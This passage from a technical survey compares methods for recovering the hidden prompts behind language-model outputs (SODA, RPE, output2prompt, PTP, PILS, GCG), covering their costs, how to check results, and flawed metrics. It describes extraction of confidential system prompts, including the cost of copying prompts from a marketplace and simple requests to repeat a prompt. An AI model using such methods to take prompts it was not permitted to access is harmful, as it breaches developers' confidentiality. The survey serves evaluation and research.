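A fluency penalty is a direct way to include a prior over prompts. Skapars and colleagues gave SODA's penalty a weight of 0.009, far below the weight of 1 that Bayes' rule gives the prior. The penalty slightly raised the rate of exact matches on children's stories and on Reddit comments (from 87.6% to 88.7%) but lowered it on random tokens.

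The loss on random tokens is what we would expect from Bayes' rule. Every token was equally likely in those prompts, so the right prior was flat, but the penalty pushed the search towards ordinary language.

The gains on natural text were small, probably because the logits already identified the prompt. The prior could guide the search, but it wasn't needed to choose among matching prompts. It should matter more when the searcher has only text and several prompts fit equally well, but Skapars and colleagues did not test the penalty in that setting.

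When a language model proposes the candidates, its sampling probabilities act as a prior, even without a penalty term in the objective. If it drew prompts according to the log-priors in the invented example, the garbled prompt would appear about once in 10³⁹ draws, so RPE, which tests 30 prompts, would almost certainly never score it.

This kind of prior includes the model's habits. It also affects SALVE, Hu and colleagues' own method, because a model writes the final prompt. One hidden prompt began, "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." SALVE returned a prompt for "a highly enthusiastic and knowledgeable assistant with a profound love for cats".

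The recovered prompt has the right subject, but it is written like a typical system prompt. Across all 20 runs, SALVE's prompts were more predictable as text than the hidden ones, with an average negative log probability of 2.46 per token compared with 2.80. Such a prompt can help a developer learn what a dataset will teach a model, but it is little help to someone who needs the exact words of the original.

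### Checking a recovered prompt

A searcher with many outputs can hold some back to test the result, for example by searching with 80 outputs and scoring the prompt found on the other 20. A prompt that fits chance features of the first 80 will do worse on the other 20, while the hidden prompt should do about equally well on both.

To interpret the held-back score, the searcher can have the model write new replies to the recovered prompt and calculate their average log probability under that prompt. If the recovered prompt is the hidden one, the held-back outputs should have about the same average. An average of −38 for the new replies and −49 for the held-back outputs suggests that the two prompts differ. This comparison would also expose a prompt that copies one observed output, because the model's replies to it would be almost certain and the other outputs very unlikely.

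A recovered prompt can score well on held-back outputs without having the right meaning. Hu and colleagues held back 500 number sequences to test several methods, including GBDA, which searches over mixtures of tokens. They also gave Qwen each recovered prompt and asked for its favorite animal.

| Prompt | Loss per token on held-back sequences | How often Qwen named the hidden prompt's animal |
|---|---|---|
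| Hidden prompt | 0.410 | 98% |
| SALVE's prompts | 0.437 | 88% |
| GBDA's garbled prompts | 0.452 | 9% |
| No prompt | 0.523 | 4% |

GBDA's prompts predicted the numbers almost as well as SALVE's, but they hardly affected which animal the model chose. Tests on the held-out outputs could not detect this because those outputs were all number sequences. Anyone who can still query the system with the hidden prompt should therefore compare the hidden and recovered prompts on new kinds of questions.

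Agreement between several searches is another sign that they have found the original prompt. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) applies this idea to attempts to make a model reveal its prompt, on the reasoning that consistent answers are less likely to be invented.

Agreement between searches means little if they share a weakness. None of the 20 OPRO runs in the animal test named the animal, so a searcher who trusted their agreement would have ruled it out. SODA makes no random choices until step 1,500, so repeated runs that finish before then are identical and their agreement adds no evidence. Varying the starting points, using a different proposing model, or dividing the outputs between searches would be more informative than repeating the same search.

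Methods such as SODA need the prompt's length in advance, but the searcher can also try several lengths. Skapars and colleagues hid prompts of one to five tokens and searched for each at all five lengths, for up to 10,000 steps. At the correct length, SODA found a match for every prompt of up to three tokens, 98.4% of four-token prompts and 94.7% of five-token prompts. It never reported a match at a wrong length.

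When logits are available, finding a matching prompt at one length and none at the others is good evidence that the match is the original prompt. Searching at the wrong lengths also gives some idea of what would happen with a forged output, because no prompt of the assumed length had produced the logits.

### What a failed search shows

Skapars and colleagues use SODA's past success rate to show how the developer of the insulting quiz model could interpret a failed search. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps. If it finds no prompt in that time, they conclude with 90% confidence that any prompt behind the output is not four tokens long.

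However, 90% is the chance that the search succeeds if a four-token prompt exists. The developer wants to know the chance that one exists after the search has failed, which also depends on how likely it was beforehand. If that earlier probability is p and the search misses a fraction m of such prompts, Bayes' rule gives

P(prompt exists | search failed) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

The next table applies this formula to four-token prompts, using SODA's success rates on random tokens with logits.

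| Model and search length | Success rate | If p was 10% | If p was 50% | If p was 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M, 1,000 steps | 90% | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| TinyStories-33M, 100,000 steps | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 5% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, 100,000 steps | 74.1% | 3% | 21% | 70% |

Skapars and colleagues' conclusion is about right if the developer starts at even odds that a four-token prompt exists. If the developer starts out 90% sure, the failed search of 1,000 steps leaves the odds close to even.

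Even if the complaint is real, the prompt is unlikely to have had exactly four tokens. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the user is telling the truth, and a 5% chance that a truthful user's prompt had four tokens, the failed search lowers the chance that the user is truthful only to about 49%. Most of the remaining possibilities are longer prompts, which SODA often misses. Even on TinyStories-33M, it found only 13.6% of ten-token prompts in 100,000 steps, and on Qwen-2.5-3B it found none.

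The success rate should be measured on prompts similar to the one in dispute. SODA recovers natural text more easily than random tokens, so 90% may be too low for an ordinary sentence on a model trained on similar text. It would be far too high for a long message full of names and numbers.

The rate also applies only if the developer has logits. When SODA used 25 tokens of greedy text instead of logits, it found only 14.8% of prompts of up to three tokens. At that rate, a failed search would lower the probability that such a prompt exists from 50% to only 46%.

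Running the same 1,000 steps again would add nothing, but a longer search would provide more evidence, as the results for TinyStories-33M show.

If the quiz model samples its replies, almost any prompt could produce the insult with some tiny probability, so it may not help to ask whether a prompt for it exists. The developer would learn more by estimating how likely the insult is after the kinds of questions people ask a quiz model.

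## Query and computing costs

A longer search makes a failure more informative, but it also costs more. Papers on prompt recovery often merge three separate budgets:

- **Observed outputs** come from the hidden prompt, so only someone who can still run that prompt can produce more of them.
- **Trial calls** go to a model that the searcher can run freely, usually through a provider's paid service.
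- **Computation** is time on the searcher's own hardware. Running an open model at home uses this budget, even though each run is also a trial call.

Someone who finds a marketing plan online has one output and can't get another from the same prompt. They could afford thousands of trial calls, but those wouldn't show which of the plan's details the prompt required. Someone copying thousands of prompts from a marketplace would run short of trial calls first, because providers charge for each call and limit how fast customers can send them. A developer looking for backdoor triggers in their own model can get as many logits as they want, but is limited by GPU time.

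The number of observed outputs can also be a misleading guide to the number of queries. Morris and colleagues' inverter reads the probability of every token, which many services don't return. According to *PTP*, the number of responses needed to collect those probabilities is the vocabulary size times the number of bits of precision. With Llama-2's 32,000 tokens and ten bits, that would be 320,000 queries to the system that holds the hidden prompt. Collecting text outputs can take far fewer queries. In Li and Klabjan's tests, one query asked a chatbot for 16 scenarios in which the chatbot would be useful, and each scenario counted as an output.

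The table compares the main methods. Output2prompt is the trained inverter with which Li and Klabjan compared RPE.

| Method | Observed from the hidden prompt | Work for each prompt | Model calls for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPE | 5 texts | 230 calls | None |
| output2prompt | Up to 64 texts | One run of the inverter | 1,920,000 |
| PTP | 1 text | One run of the inverter | About 150,000 per pass |
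| Genetic search | 1 text | About 73,000 candidates in 350 minutes | None |
| GCG and ARCA | Logits of one token | About 490,700 forward passes each | None |
| SODA | Logits of one token | Up to 100,000 steps | None |

### Inside RPE's 230 calls

The steps of RPE account for about 210 of the 230 calls, if GPT-3.5 compares each candidate's reply with the five observed replies one at a time. Writing and running the first five candidates takes ten calls. Each revision then takes eight: five comparisons, a summary, a rewrite and a test. Five revisions in each of five rounds add 200 calls. Separate comparisons seem more likely than a single call covering all five, which would bring the total to only 110.

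Only 30 of RPE's 230 calls test a candidate. A revision takes seven calls to write and one to test, so testing each candidate only once seems a poor way to save calls. Three more tests of every candidate would halve the sampling noise and raise the total to 320 calls.

Li and Klabjan report about 100,000 input tokens and 30,000 output tokens per recovered prompt, or an average of 435 in and 130 out for each call. The input is larger partly because the comparisons have to include the observed replies again in every round. If p_in and p_out are a provider's prices per million tokens, one run costs

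0.1 × p_in + 0.03 × p_out

At illustrative prices of $1 for input and $5 for output, the search would cost 25 cents. It could cost several times as much on a newer model that reasons before replying, because that model would use more output tokens than GPT-3.5 did.

The cost matters more to researchers, who have to recover hundreds of prompts. Li and Klabjan tested RPE on three sets totaling 300 prompts, using outputs from two models. At 230 calls per recovery, that takes 138,000 calls, not counting ablations. They took only 20 prompts from each collection for their main test set because of OpenAI's prices.

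If RPE processes its five candidates in parallel, a run has about 22 stages that must happen in order. At five seconds per call, the run would take just under two minutes, compared with 19 minutes if the calls ran one at a time.

### GPU time for gradient methods

In the comparison by Skapars and colleagues, GCG ran for 700 rounds. Each round took one forward pass to compute the gradient and 700 to test replacements, for a total of 490,700 passes. ARCA tested the same number of replacements but also averaged ten gradients for each position it updated, which added about 7,000 passes.

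SODA makes two forward passes and one backward pass per step because it runs both the mixture and the real tokens. A backward pass that leaves the weights unchanged takes about as much computation as a forward pass. A full search of 100,000 steps therefore equals about 300,000 forward passes, somewhat fewer than GCG makes. Skapars and colleagues set the limits for GCG and ARCA so that their worst-case times would be similar to SODA's.

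They give these times for SODA, with the figures in italics calculated from the others. The first two are for seven-token prompts.

| Model | 1,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 12 seconds | *20 minutes* |
| GPT-2 Small (85 million parameters) | 30 seconds | *50 minutes* |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | *15 seconds* | 24.7 minutes |

SODA's reported running time is half as long on a model with three billion parameters as on one with 85 million, so the test conditions must have differed. Skapars and colleagues used two kinds of GPU, and running many prompts in parallel lowers the average time for each. A search takes minutes rather than days on small models, but these figures are no basis for estimating the time on a large one.

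These times also assume that the searcher knows the prompt's length. Trying every length from one to ten tokens on TinyStories-33M could take over three hours. The longest passages that SODA recovered needed 100 starting points each, which multiplies the computation again, though the searches can run in parallel.

SODA restarts every 1,500 steps, so a full search makes 67 starts. On TinyStories-33M, full searches found 13.6% of ten-token prompts. If every start had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 0.2%, and finding half the prompts would take roughly 480,000 steps, or an hour and a half, per prompt. It would probably take longer, since some prompts are harder than others and the search tends to find the easier ones sooner.

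### When training an inverter is cheaper

The developers of output2prompt trained it on 30,000 prompts with 64 outputs each, which is where the 1,920,000 calls come from. RPE needs no training but makes 230 calls for every prompt. The two totals are equal after N prompts, where

230 × N = 1,920,000

This gives a break-even point of about 8,350 prompts. If the 64 outputs that the inverter takes as input for each prompt also count as calls, the right side becomes 1,920,000 + 64 × N and the break-even point rises to about 11,570. Also counting RPE's five observed outputs lowers it to about 11,230.

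The last two figures are sums of observed outputs and trial calls, which are not interchangeable. Someone who has only the marketing plan found online cannot get the other 63 outputs by making more trial calls.

Calls also differ in length. If output2prompt's training outputs averaged 100 tokens, they would contain as many output tokens as 6,400 runs of RPE, or 19,200 runs if they averaged 300 tokens. The calculation also omits the computation for training the inverter, which has 222 million parameters.

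Other factors left out of the comparison favor the inverter. Its developers can generate the training outputs with an open model on their own hardware, without paying a provider. One inverter can also be used on several target models. Li and Klabjan, for example, gave GPT-3.5's outputs to a version of output2prompt trained on outputs from Llama-2 Chat. Once someone publishes a trained inverter, other users pay nothing for training, so they have no break-even point to reach.

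In each training pass of *PTP*, the target model generates one sequence for every token in its vocabulary, starting from that token. For Qwen3-0.6B, this means about 150,000 sequences of 256 tokens, or 38 million tokens, which take about an hour to generate on one A100 data-center GPU. Every pass uses new sequences, so ten passes would require generating ten times as many tokens. Sequences of 64 tokens would reduce the number of tokens by three quarters, but longer sequences gave better results.

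One such pass makes as many calls as about 650 runs of RPE and generates as many output tokens as 1,280 runs. Thirteen passes would exceed output2prompt's 1,920,000 calls. The hour on one GPU is for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and a larger target would take longer. On a commercial service, the 38 million output tokens in each pass would cost about $190 at an illustrative price of $5 per million.

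Training an inverter on logits can take fewer runs of the target model than searching for a single prompt. Skapars and colleagues trained one on 400,000 random prompts, using the logits of one output token for each. Collecting those logits takes about 400,000 forward passes, fewer than GCG made for one prompt. The inverter recovered far fewer prompts exactly than SODA did, so its main advantage was that it needed little computation.

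### More candidates or more tests

A searcher limited to 120 test runs could test 120 candidates once, 30 candidates four times, or 12 candidates ten times. Testing more candidates improves the chance that a very good one is among them, while testing each candidate more times makes the searcher more likely to recognize it.

The best division depends on the noise. Suppose the candidates' true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The table shows how far the chosen candidate's true score would exceed the average.

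| Noise in a single test (standard deviation) | 120 candidates, 1 test each | 30 candidates, 4 tests each | 12 candidates, 10 tests each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.115 | 0.099 | 0.080 |
| 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.069 |

Testing as many candidates as possible works best when there is little noise, but testing each one four times works better when the noise is twice as large as the real differences between candidates.

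The table assumes that writing candidates takes no calls. If writing each one takes seven calls, as in RPE, then writing 120 candidates and testing each once takes 960 calls, while writing 30 and testing each four times takes 330. Repeated testing is then the better use of calls except at the lowest noise level, where the extra candidates still improve the result somewhat but require more calls.

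Early elimination gives more tests to the candidates that do well. In successive halving, the searcher might test 32 candidates once, keep the best 16 and test them twice more, then test the best eight four more times and the best four eight more times. Each stage takes 32 tests, for a total of 128. The last four candidates get 15 tests each, compared with four if the searcher had divided the tests equally. A good candidate can still drop out after one unlucky test, but it only has to finish in the top half to survive the first stage.

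Statisticians call the general problem best-arm identification, after a gambler who has a fixed number of pulls to find the slot machine with the best odds and does not care about winnings along the way. Prompt search has the same goal, since a bad candidate uses up only the calls needed to test it. Racing methods, a related approach, drop a candidate as soon as the evidence against it is strong enough. The genetic search's progressive scoring saves computation in a similar way.

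It also helps to save some runs for retesting the finalists, since the winner may only have been lucky. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, estimated this bias when they revised a mental-health chatbot's prompt over eight rounds of tests on real users. The measured gains added up to a 29.4% increase in the share of users who returned the next day, which fell to 13.2% after a correction for choosing the winner each time. Retesting removes the bias only if the searcher leaves the old scores out of the average.

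Methods that score logits don't need repeated tests, but they still have to divide their budget between rounds and candidates. Skapars and colleagues tried several ratios of rounds to candidates for GCG before choosing 700 of each.

### Measured results under tight budgets

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, tested these choices with budgets of a few hundred calls. Their October 2026 study concerns task prompts, which tell a model how to do a job such as answering questions or writing code. Their method, BudgetAPO, measures the noise before deciding how many examples to use:

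1. Run the starting prompt on 16 examples and compute the standard deviation of its scores, σ.
2. Set the number of test examples to s = (σ / 0.10)², but no fewer than 10 and no more than 30. This aims for a standard error of 0.10 in each prompt's average score.
3. Have a language model read up to three failures and write two new prompts.
4. Test both on the same s examples, and keep a new prompt only if it beats the current one.
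5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the remaining calls cannot cover another round.

A budget of B calls allows (B − 16 − s) / (2s) complete rounds, rounded down, where s is the number of examples. With 250 calls, this gives 11 rounds with 10 examples and 4 rounds with 25.

Scoring every prompt on the same examples removes some of the noise from the comparison. Otherwise, one prompt could score higher just because its examples were easier. When two prompts share examples, their scores usually rise or fall together, so the difference between them varies less.

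Liu and colleagues compared six methods on five open models and seven benchmarks, with 250 calls per run. The starting prompt, "You are a helpful assistant," averaged 59.0%. BudgetAPO reached 63.5%, and the next best method, OPRO, reached 61.5%. GEPA, a more elaborate method, returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of its runs, compared with 13% for BudgetAPO. On five of the seven benchmarks, GEPA's first validation pass required 300 examples, more than the whole budget.

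Additional calls soon stopped helping. On GPT-OSS-20B, BudgetAPO scored 64.9% with 100 calls and 67.0% with 150, then stayed between 65.2% and 66.4% up to 400. On Gemma-4-31B, it scored 68.4% with 100 calls and about 71.5% with 250 to 1,000.

It is less clear that adapting the number of examples to the noise made the difference. On Gemma-4-31B, using 20 examples for every task lowered the average from 71.6% to 69.8%. But most of that loss came from HotpotQA, where the score fell by 8.2 points. Over the other six benchmarks, the average loss was about 0.6 points. In all three HotpotQA runs, BudgetAPO had used the minimum of ten examples, which allowed 11 rounds instead of five. Its advantage there probably came from the extra rounds, even though its tests were less precise. Redrawing the examples every round also lowered the HotpotQA score by 8.4 points, but barely lowered the average across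 the other benchmarks.

The number of prompts written per round had little effect on the average, which was 71.1% with one, 71.6% with two and 70.3% with three. Liu and colleagues did not compare BudgetAPO with racing or best-arm methods, so their results don't show whether a fixed number of tests is better than early elimination.

Nobody has tested BudgetAPO on prompt recovery, where the noise has a different source. RPE already has the benefit of shared examples because it compares every candidate with the same five observed replies. The remaining noise comes from each candidate's own reply, which sharing examples does not reduce. A searcher could still use BudgetAPO's first step, running one candidate 16 times to decide how many runs the others need.

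The budgets also differ in which calls they include. Liu and colleagues count only the calls that test a prompt, not the calls that write one. By that measure, RPE uses about 30 calls, and a budget of 250 would let it test each of its 30 candidates eight times.

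## Fidelity compared with trained inverters

Whether an inverter is worth training also depends on how good its answers are, and published comparisons disagree on this. Li and Klabjan found that RPE beat the inverter output2prompt. PTP's developers later tested both against their own method and found that RPE recovered almost nothing. The two tests used different prompts, models, measures and training data, each of which affected the result.

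### How the inverters work

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov introduced output2prompt in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024). They fine-tuned T5, an older text-to-text model, to reconstruct a prompt from many of its outputs. The method needs only the text of those outputs, which can come from ordinary questions.

PTP predicts text backwards, one token at a time. Its developers generate text with the target model, reverse the order of the tokens, and train a new model to continue the reversed text. From "soil aerate to ways two", for example, it would learn to predict "Name". To recover a prompt, PTP takes a single reply in reverse and continues it, which produces the prompt from end to beginning. A short second stage of training uses 400 real prompts and the target model's replies to them.

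*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduces PILS, an inverter that takes probabilities as input instead of text. It was built to improve on the inverter of Morris and colleagues, which used the full list of probabilities for one output token. PILS uses the lists for 16 or more output tokens and compresses them, because the full lists would be too much data.

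The compression works because the model computes all its logits from one hidden state h, a vector of D numbers. If wᵢ is the model's output vector for token i, then

log pᵢ = wᵢ · h − log Z

Z is the sum in the softmax, which is the same for every token. Subtracting the log probability of a reference token r removes it:

log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

Each token gives one linear equation in the D unknowns, so D well-chosen tokens contain as much information as the whole vocabulary. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues estimate that about 4,600 log probabilities can replace the full set of 100,277. The inverter learns to use the differences directly, so it does not have to solve the equations.

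PILS was trained on two million prompts and compared with earlier inverters. The table shows the percentage of prompts each inverter recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat. The last two columns cover kinds of prompts that were not in the training set.

| Inverter | Prompts like the training data | Coding instructions | Requests to an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best version by Morris and colleagues | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
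| output2prompt | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| PILS, 16 output tokens | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| PILS, 64 output tokens | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

More output tokens help because some parts of a prompt affect only the later part of the reply. In one example, PILS could not recover the word "afraid" until the model had written "fear".

Newer models may be harder to invert. Using 32 output tokens, on prompts like its training data, PILS recovered 45.4% of prompts from Llama 2 Chat and 32.6% from Llama 3 Instruct.

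Recovering prompts from Llama 2 without chat training may not require an inverter or a search. The best of several requests to repeat the prompt recovered 61.5% of the coding instructions exactly, compared with 48.1% for PILS. The same approach recovered none from the chat version.

### Two tests with opposite results

Li and Klabjan measured the cosine similarity between recovered and hidden prompts. On average across their three test sets, RPE beat output2prompt by 6.2% on outputs from Llama-2 Chat and by 10.9% on outputs from GPT-3.5.

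RPE's larger lead on GPT-3.5 is unsurprising, because output2prompt was trained on Llama-2's outputs, whereas RPE used GPT-3.5 itself to propose and test prompts. Output2prompt may also have received too few outputs. In an example from the paper, it received the same five replies as RPE, although it was trained on 64 per prompt.

A second comparison, on system prompts, allows for both problems by using a version of output2prompt trained on GPT-3.5 and varying the number of outputs it receives. Under one of the two embedding models, RPE led by 20.4% when the inverter received five of its usual 64 outputs, and by 11.7% when it received RPE's own five. When the inverter received all 64, RPE still led by 8.1% using only five outputs. Much of the lead therefore came from giving the inverter too few outputs.

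RPE also wrote more usable prompts than output2prompt. For the cat drawn with keyboard characters, output2prompt returned a string of fragments and unknown-character markers, because T5's vocabulary lacks some of the symbols. The system-prompt version of output2prompt tended to write every prompt in the same format, probably because all its training prompts had that format.

*PTP* used 100 prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and replies from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small chat model. These are its main results, on a scale from 0 to 100. The output2prompt row is for the version trained on the most data.

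| Method | "Exact" score | ROUGE-L, prompts | Cosine similarity, prompts | ROUGE-L, replies | Cosine similarity, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTP | 64.8 | 67.0 | 86.1 | 71.4 | 88.1 |
| output2prompt | 25.4 | 69.9 | 89.4 | 64.2 | 86.2 |
| RPE | 0.6 | 11.9 | 65.3 | 34.4 | 88.8 |

The last two columns compare the original replies with the model's replies to the recovered prompts. By cosine similarity, RPE's prompts reproduced the replies about as well as PTP's did, with a difference of 0.7 points that is well within the noise. But the replies to RPE's prompts shared much less wording with the originals, so they were probably about the same subjects without giving the same answers.

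RPE's low scores are hard to interpret because *PTP* does not report how many replies RPE received or which model proposed its prompts. The paper says only that RPE ran in its strongest reported configuration, which normally means five replies. RPE would have been at a disadvantage if it had received only one reply, or if its prompts had been proposed by Qwen3-0.6B, a much weaker writer than GPT-3.5.

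A ROUGE-L of 11.9 is very low even for a single guess. In tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5's few-shot guesses scored between 35 and 54. The prompts were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the proposing model was weak or that there was a problem in the set-up. PTP's developers conclude that prompting a capable model cannot replace a trained inverter, but their test would support this only if the model they prompted was capable.

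### What the "Exact" column measures

*PTP* defines its exact score as whether the recovered prompt is identical to the original. But its scores, such as 64.77, cannot be percentages of whole prompts, because 100 test prompts would give whole-number percentages.

Averaging several runs could explain the decimals, but the paper's match scores still can't be percentages of identical prompts. An identical prompt has a Token F1 of 100, so the average Token F1 must be at least as high as the percentage of identical prompts. For all three methods, the average Token F1 is lower than the match score, at 63.6 for PTP, 21.0 for output2prompt and 0.3 for RPE.

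Token F1 must also be an unusual version of the measure, because output2prompt scored 69.9 on ROUGE-L, and two prompts cannot share that many words in the same order if they share only 21% of their words.

Both scores make sense if they compare the prompts position by position. Suppose the hidden prompt is "Name two ways to aerate soil" and the recovered one is "Name any two ways to aerate soil". The extra word shifts every word after it by one position, so only "Name" is in the right place. The position score is one in six, while ROUGE-L is 0.92.

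This would explain output2prompt's results, since it seems to have found many of the right words but put them in slightly different positions. PTP's exact score is close to its ROUGE-L, which suggests that its prompts were usually either almost perfect or quite wrong. The paper's histograms show this pattern, with a large group of near-perfect prompts and a smaller group of poor ones. PTP is therefore probably much better at recovering the original wording, but output2prompt's prompts were slightly closer to the originals by ROUGE-L and cosine similarity.

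### Training on prompts from the same source

The 400 real prompts in PTP's second stage also came from ShareGPT. In another test, the developers replaced them with 30,000 prompts from a different collection. The table compares PTP's BLEU scores on the ShareGPT test set with those of output2prompt, which also trained on 30,000 prompts from the other collection.

| Inverter | Without ShareGPT prompts | With 400 ShareGPT prompts |
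|---|---|---|
| PTP | 25.8 | 63.1 |
| output2prompt | 34.3 | 40.6 |

PTP's score fell by more than half, and output2prompt did better. According to *PTP*, the second stage mainly improves the formatting of the prompts, since validation error barely changes during that stage. But a difference of 37 points suggests that PTP also learned how ShareGPT users tend to phrase things. A model trained only on the 400 prompts failed to learn the task.

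The first column is the better guide for someone who has a single reply from an unknown user, because they usually have no collection of prompts from the same source.

PTP can also write several different prompts for the same reply. For a reply about finding out competitors' prices, the third of seven samples matched the original question exactly. A search would run the samples through the target model and keep the best match, but PTP's developers skipped this step to limit computation.

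### Random and familiar prompts

An inverter does best when hidden prompts resemble its training prompts, but it loses that advantage when the prompts are random tokens. Skapars and colleagues trained inverters on 400,000 random prompts of one to ten tokens. Given logits from TinyStories-33M, the inverter recovered 3.9% of new random prompts exactly, compared with 79.5% for SODA. Given 25 tokens of text instead of logits, the inverter recovered 0.5% and SODA 3.6%.

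Even one-token prompts, which made up a tenth of the test, were difficult for the inverter. If the training prompts were spread evenly over the ten lengths, about 36,000 had one token, excluding the tenth set aside for validation. Drawn at random, these would include only about half of the 50,257 possible tokens. SODA doesn't need training examples of a token, because it can test any token on the model itself.

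The inverters did much better on natural language. This table shows the percentage of prompts they recovered exactly from 25 tokens of text, depending on the training data.

| Training prompts | Random prompts | Reddit comments | Children's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Reddit comments | 0.3 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| Children's stories | 0.2 | 9.9 | 29.4 |

The inverter trained on stories recovered 29.4% of new stories without using the target model's weights or logits. Skapars and colleagues did not run SODA on stories using only the text, so the test doesn't show which method is better in that setting.

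### How much training an inverter needs

An inverter can recover prompts less accurately than an untrained method simply because it was trained on too few examples. Gao and colleagues compared DORY, which adds hints to a language model's guess, with the logit inverter of Morris and colleagues. They retrained the inverter on each of their three collections of prompts, with Llama-2 Chat and ChatGLM2-6B as the target models.

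With 5,000 training prompts, the inverter had a lower BLEU-1 score than DORY in all six combinations of model and collection. The gap ranged from 1.3 points, for mathematical instructions to Llama-2, to 24.4 points, for general instructions to the same model. The inverter needed at least 40,000 training prompts to match DORY in four of the combinations, 10,000 in another, and about 5,000 in the last.

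The order reversed with far more data. Nazir and colleagues compared PILS with DORY's published scores for Llama-2 Chat. On Alpaca, PILS had a BLEU score of 80.5 and DORY had 22.6. On Self-Instruct, PILS had 80.2 and DORY had 11.2.

PILS had advantages over DORY in this comparison. Its two million training prompts included other prompts from both collections, and it used much more of the probability information than DORY, which uses only the probabilities of the tokens that appear in the output. The two methods were also tested on different samples, but a gap of more than 55 points is too large for sampling to explain.

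### Prompts unlike the training data

*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* introduces Inv²A, which uses the target model to generate the recovered prompt. The only trained part is an encoder that converts the outputs into vectors. These vectors are fed directly into the target model, so the method requires the model's weights.

Its developers did not test RPE or DORY, but they did ask GPT-4o to guess each prompt after seeing four examples. GPT-4o guessed once per prompt, without any trial calls, so the results show roughly where a search with GPT-4o would start.

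output2prompt had a higher BLEU score than GPT-4o for every target model on prompts like the training data, but GPT-4o scored higher every time on a collection of requests unlike that data.

| Target model | output2prompt | GPT-4o's guess | Inv²A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 6.0 | 10.1 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 8.3 | 19.2 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 16.4 |
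| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 12.4 | 29.6 | 30.4 |

Neither inverter was retrained for these four target models. GPT-4o's four examples may have helped it if they came from the unfamiliar collection. Even so, a general model's first guess was nearly as good as that of a trained method with access to the weights. Running and revising such guesses might well close the gap, but none of these comparisons tested that with a model as capable as GPT-4o.

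Inv²A has an optional search of its own. It rewrites the observed output in three ways, recovers a prompt from each version, and keeps the prompt that makes the original output most probable. One round raised exact matches from 6.65% to 7.05%, and a second round added nothing. The search runs only when the first recovered prompt fits the output poorly, which happened for about 15% of the outputs.

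PILS also did worse away from its training conditions. When Nazir and colleagues applied a PILS inverter trained on Llama 2 to outputs from Mistral 7B Instruct, it had a Token F1 of 37.7 on ordinary instructions, compared with 61.0 for output2prompt. The researchers suspect that PILS relies on model-specific details of the probabilities, whereas an inverter that reads text has to learn more general clues.

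PILS recovered system prompts poorly even on the original model. The version that used 64 output tokens had BLEU scores of 7.7 and 10.8 on two collections of system prompts, compared with 79.4 on ordinary instructions.

### Why cosine similarity flatters poor guesses

Several of these comparisons rely on cosine similarity, which can be high even when a method has recovered almost nothing. When Skapars and colleagues gave the Prompt Inversion Attack only text, it got 0.0% of the tokens right, but its answers had an average similarity of 0.615 to the hidden prompts.

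Cosine similarity can rank methods differently from the number of private tokens they recover. In a test on personal details, SODA recovered 139 private tokens and the Prompt Inversion Attack recovered two, but the Prompt Inversion Attack had the higher cosine similarity, 0.645 compared with 0.602.

One remedy is to subtract the score of a worthless guess and stretch what remains to the range from 0 to 1:

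adjusted score = (similarity − floor) / (1 − floor)

A reasonable floor for the random prompts is 0.62, roughly what the methods scored when they got almost no tokens right. The next table applies this floor to the results with logits.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Adjusted score | Share of tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 0.943 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Prompt Inversion Attack | 0.733 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
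| GCG | 0.726 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| PEZ | 0.681 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| ARCA | 0.674 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Trained inverter | 0.631 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The adjusted scores are close to the share of tokens each method put in the right place. Here, about 70% of the tokens were wrong even at a similarity of 0.73.

The floor depends on the embedding model and the kind of text, so 0.62 does not apply everywhere. For example, RPE averaged 90.1% under one embedding model and 71.2% under another, but both averages would give an adjusted score of 0.67 if the floors were 0.70 and 0.13 respectively. Li and Klabjan did not measure the floors, so their scores show that RPE did better than output2prompt but not how close its prompts were to the originals.

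The size of a lead also depends on the embedding model. For the same recovered prompts, RPE's lead over output2prompt with 64 outputs was 8.1% under one embedding model and 2.3% under the other.

Cosine similarity can also stay high when a lot of detail is lost. When PTP's developers changed the target model from Qwen3-0.6B to Llama-2 Chat, their exact score fell from 65 to 17 and ROUGE-L fell from 67 to 33, but cosine similarity fell only from 86 to 84. Nazir and colleagues left cosine similarity out of their results because it tends to be very high for every method.

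Similar problems affect comparisons between replies. One hidden prompt in *PTP* asked whether it is appropriate to coordinate prices with competitors, and PTP returned a question about "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier". The paper describes the model's replies to the two questions as closely aligned, since both discuss competition and pricing, but the reply to the recovered question does not answer the original one.

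### Gaming the score in the Kaggle contest

In a 2024 contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, entrants had to recover the instruction that Google's Gemma model had followed to rewrite each of a set of texts. According to Ömer Yüksel, the organizers scored entries by comparing the recovered and hidden prompts with a T5 sentence-embedding model and cubing the cosine similarity to penalize wrong answers more heavily.

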